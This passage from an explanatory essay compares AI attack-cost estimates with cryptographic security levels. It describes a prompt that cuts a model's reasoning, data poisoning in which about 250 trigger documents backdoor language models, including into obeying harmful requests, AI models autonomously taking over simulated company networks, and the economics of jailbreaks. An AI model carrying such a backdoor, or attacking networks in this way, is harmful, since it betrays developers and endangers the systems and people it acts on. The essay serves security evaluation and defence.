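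Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, much as the Logjam attack forced connections to use shorter keys (Section 9). The OpenAI team found a prompt that did this and so led models to make more mistakes. The prompt worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could flag answers that took suspiciously little reasoning.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

An attacker can also act before a model is trained, by planting documents on the public web for its developer to collect as training data. This is called data poisoning. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. This implies that larger models are harder to poison, because they learn from more text.

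Researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, checked this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

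In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size but 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, where the attacker tried to make a model obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Using 100 times as much clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

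Expressing the attacker's work as a percentage of the training data therefore badly overestimates it, and the error grows with model size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 0.1 percent of the training data would be about 7,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model, 29 times as many as the attack needs, and about 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model, roughly 600 times as many.

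Meanwhile, the defender has twice as much to search each time the training data doubles. If all the documents were equally long, the 250 poisoned ones would be hidden among about 155 million in the largest model's data. But the defender has the advantage of moving second, because the attacker must choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model.

These results cover only simple backdoors, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents. More training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive later safety training. The experiments show that an estimate should count documents, but 250 might not be enough to compromise a commercial chatbot.

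### The falling price of a break-in

AI can also carry out attacks, which can lower their cost very quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network in a simulation. It completed the 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had done the same, and the best succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts (Crosley, 2026, *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*).

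AISI then built a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. The attacking model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to get administrative control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a protected form of the administrator's password. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to resist attack for much longer, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

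| Attacking model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Someone who tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol might have called it secure. The price fell by 61 percent from GPT-6 Astra to its successor. The same drop would take two and a half years if prices fell only as fast as the price of a key-search operation in Section 4, which halved about every 22 months.

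The $168 is not an estimate for a typical company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and one Windows password protection was off. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network. But better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. Real networks also differ from the simulated one, which was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems.

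The budget matters because these models often succeed more with more tokens, as AISI and the security company Irregular found (AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). A test that stops too early can therefore make a system look safer than it is. The technology writer Drew Breunig concluded that defenders must now outspend attackers, according to Crosley. But extra spending may help defenders less than attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which compared AI agents on attack and defence, concludes that for agents investigating possible intrusions, using tools carefully and knowing where to look in the records matter more than the amount of reasoning.

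### Why these measurements are weaker than a security level

Published figures for how long experts need to defeat a model's safeguards range from minutes to thousands of hours. Each figure reflects particular people using the methods they knew. Attackers adapt to each defence, and after developers train a model against known attacks, someone often finds a new one. Zaremba and colleagues quote the researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary of adversarial machine learning: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

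Finding an attack can also take far more work than using it. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and 10,000 people copy it, the original work averages only 36 seconds per copy. Cryptographers can limit this problem by giving every user a different key, but a chatbot's users all share one model. The company that runs the model can block a jailbreak once it notices it, but not on copies of a model whose weights it has released.

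AI models also change too quickly to build up a record like that of AES. Cryptanalysts have attacked the same cipher for a quarter of a century, and a result from 2005 still applies to it. The testers' results on o1-preview provide little evidence about a model released in late 2026.

Cryptographic estimates are also empirical, but the evidence behind them is much stronger than the evidence for AI systems. Nobody has proved that breaking AES-128 takes 2^128 steps, and SIKE survived for 11 years before two researchers broke it in an hour (Section 7), so a security level should not be treated as a proven fact. However, cryptanalysts agree on what counts as a break, and they can solve small versions of a problem and use a formula to estimate how much computation the full version would take. Howe and colleagues looked for similar formulas for AI systems, but theirs became less favourable to the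 defender when the attack changed.

Cryptographers also have a large margin for error, which defenders lack when an attack on an AI system takes 22.6 attempts. If AES-128 lost 40 bits of security, finding a key would still cost about $270 million at Section 4's price for custom chips.

### What a claim about attack cost should state

OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but the refusal rate alone doesn't determine how many attempts an attack takes. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average. If a few prompts always worked, an attacker who knew one would need only one attempt.

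A useful claim would state:

- the version of the system, the defences in operation, and what counts as a successful attack
- the attacker's access, including whether they can read the weights or the reasoning and how often they can retry
- the budget in money, time and expert labour, and which AI models the attacker can use
- the success rate at that budget, the number of trials, and whether a successful attack works again for other people
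- the date of the test

Suppose that in December 2026, 20 specialists with ordinary customer access each spent 40 hours and $10,000 trying to get one kind of forbidden answer from a model, and all of them failed. If they were a random sample of the attackers the developer worries about, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 14 percent of such attackers would succeed on that budget. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 specialists, all of whom would have to fail, and $3 million before paying for their time. Lowering it to 2^-40, a probability cryptographers routinely work with, would take over three trillion specialists.
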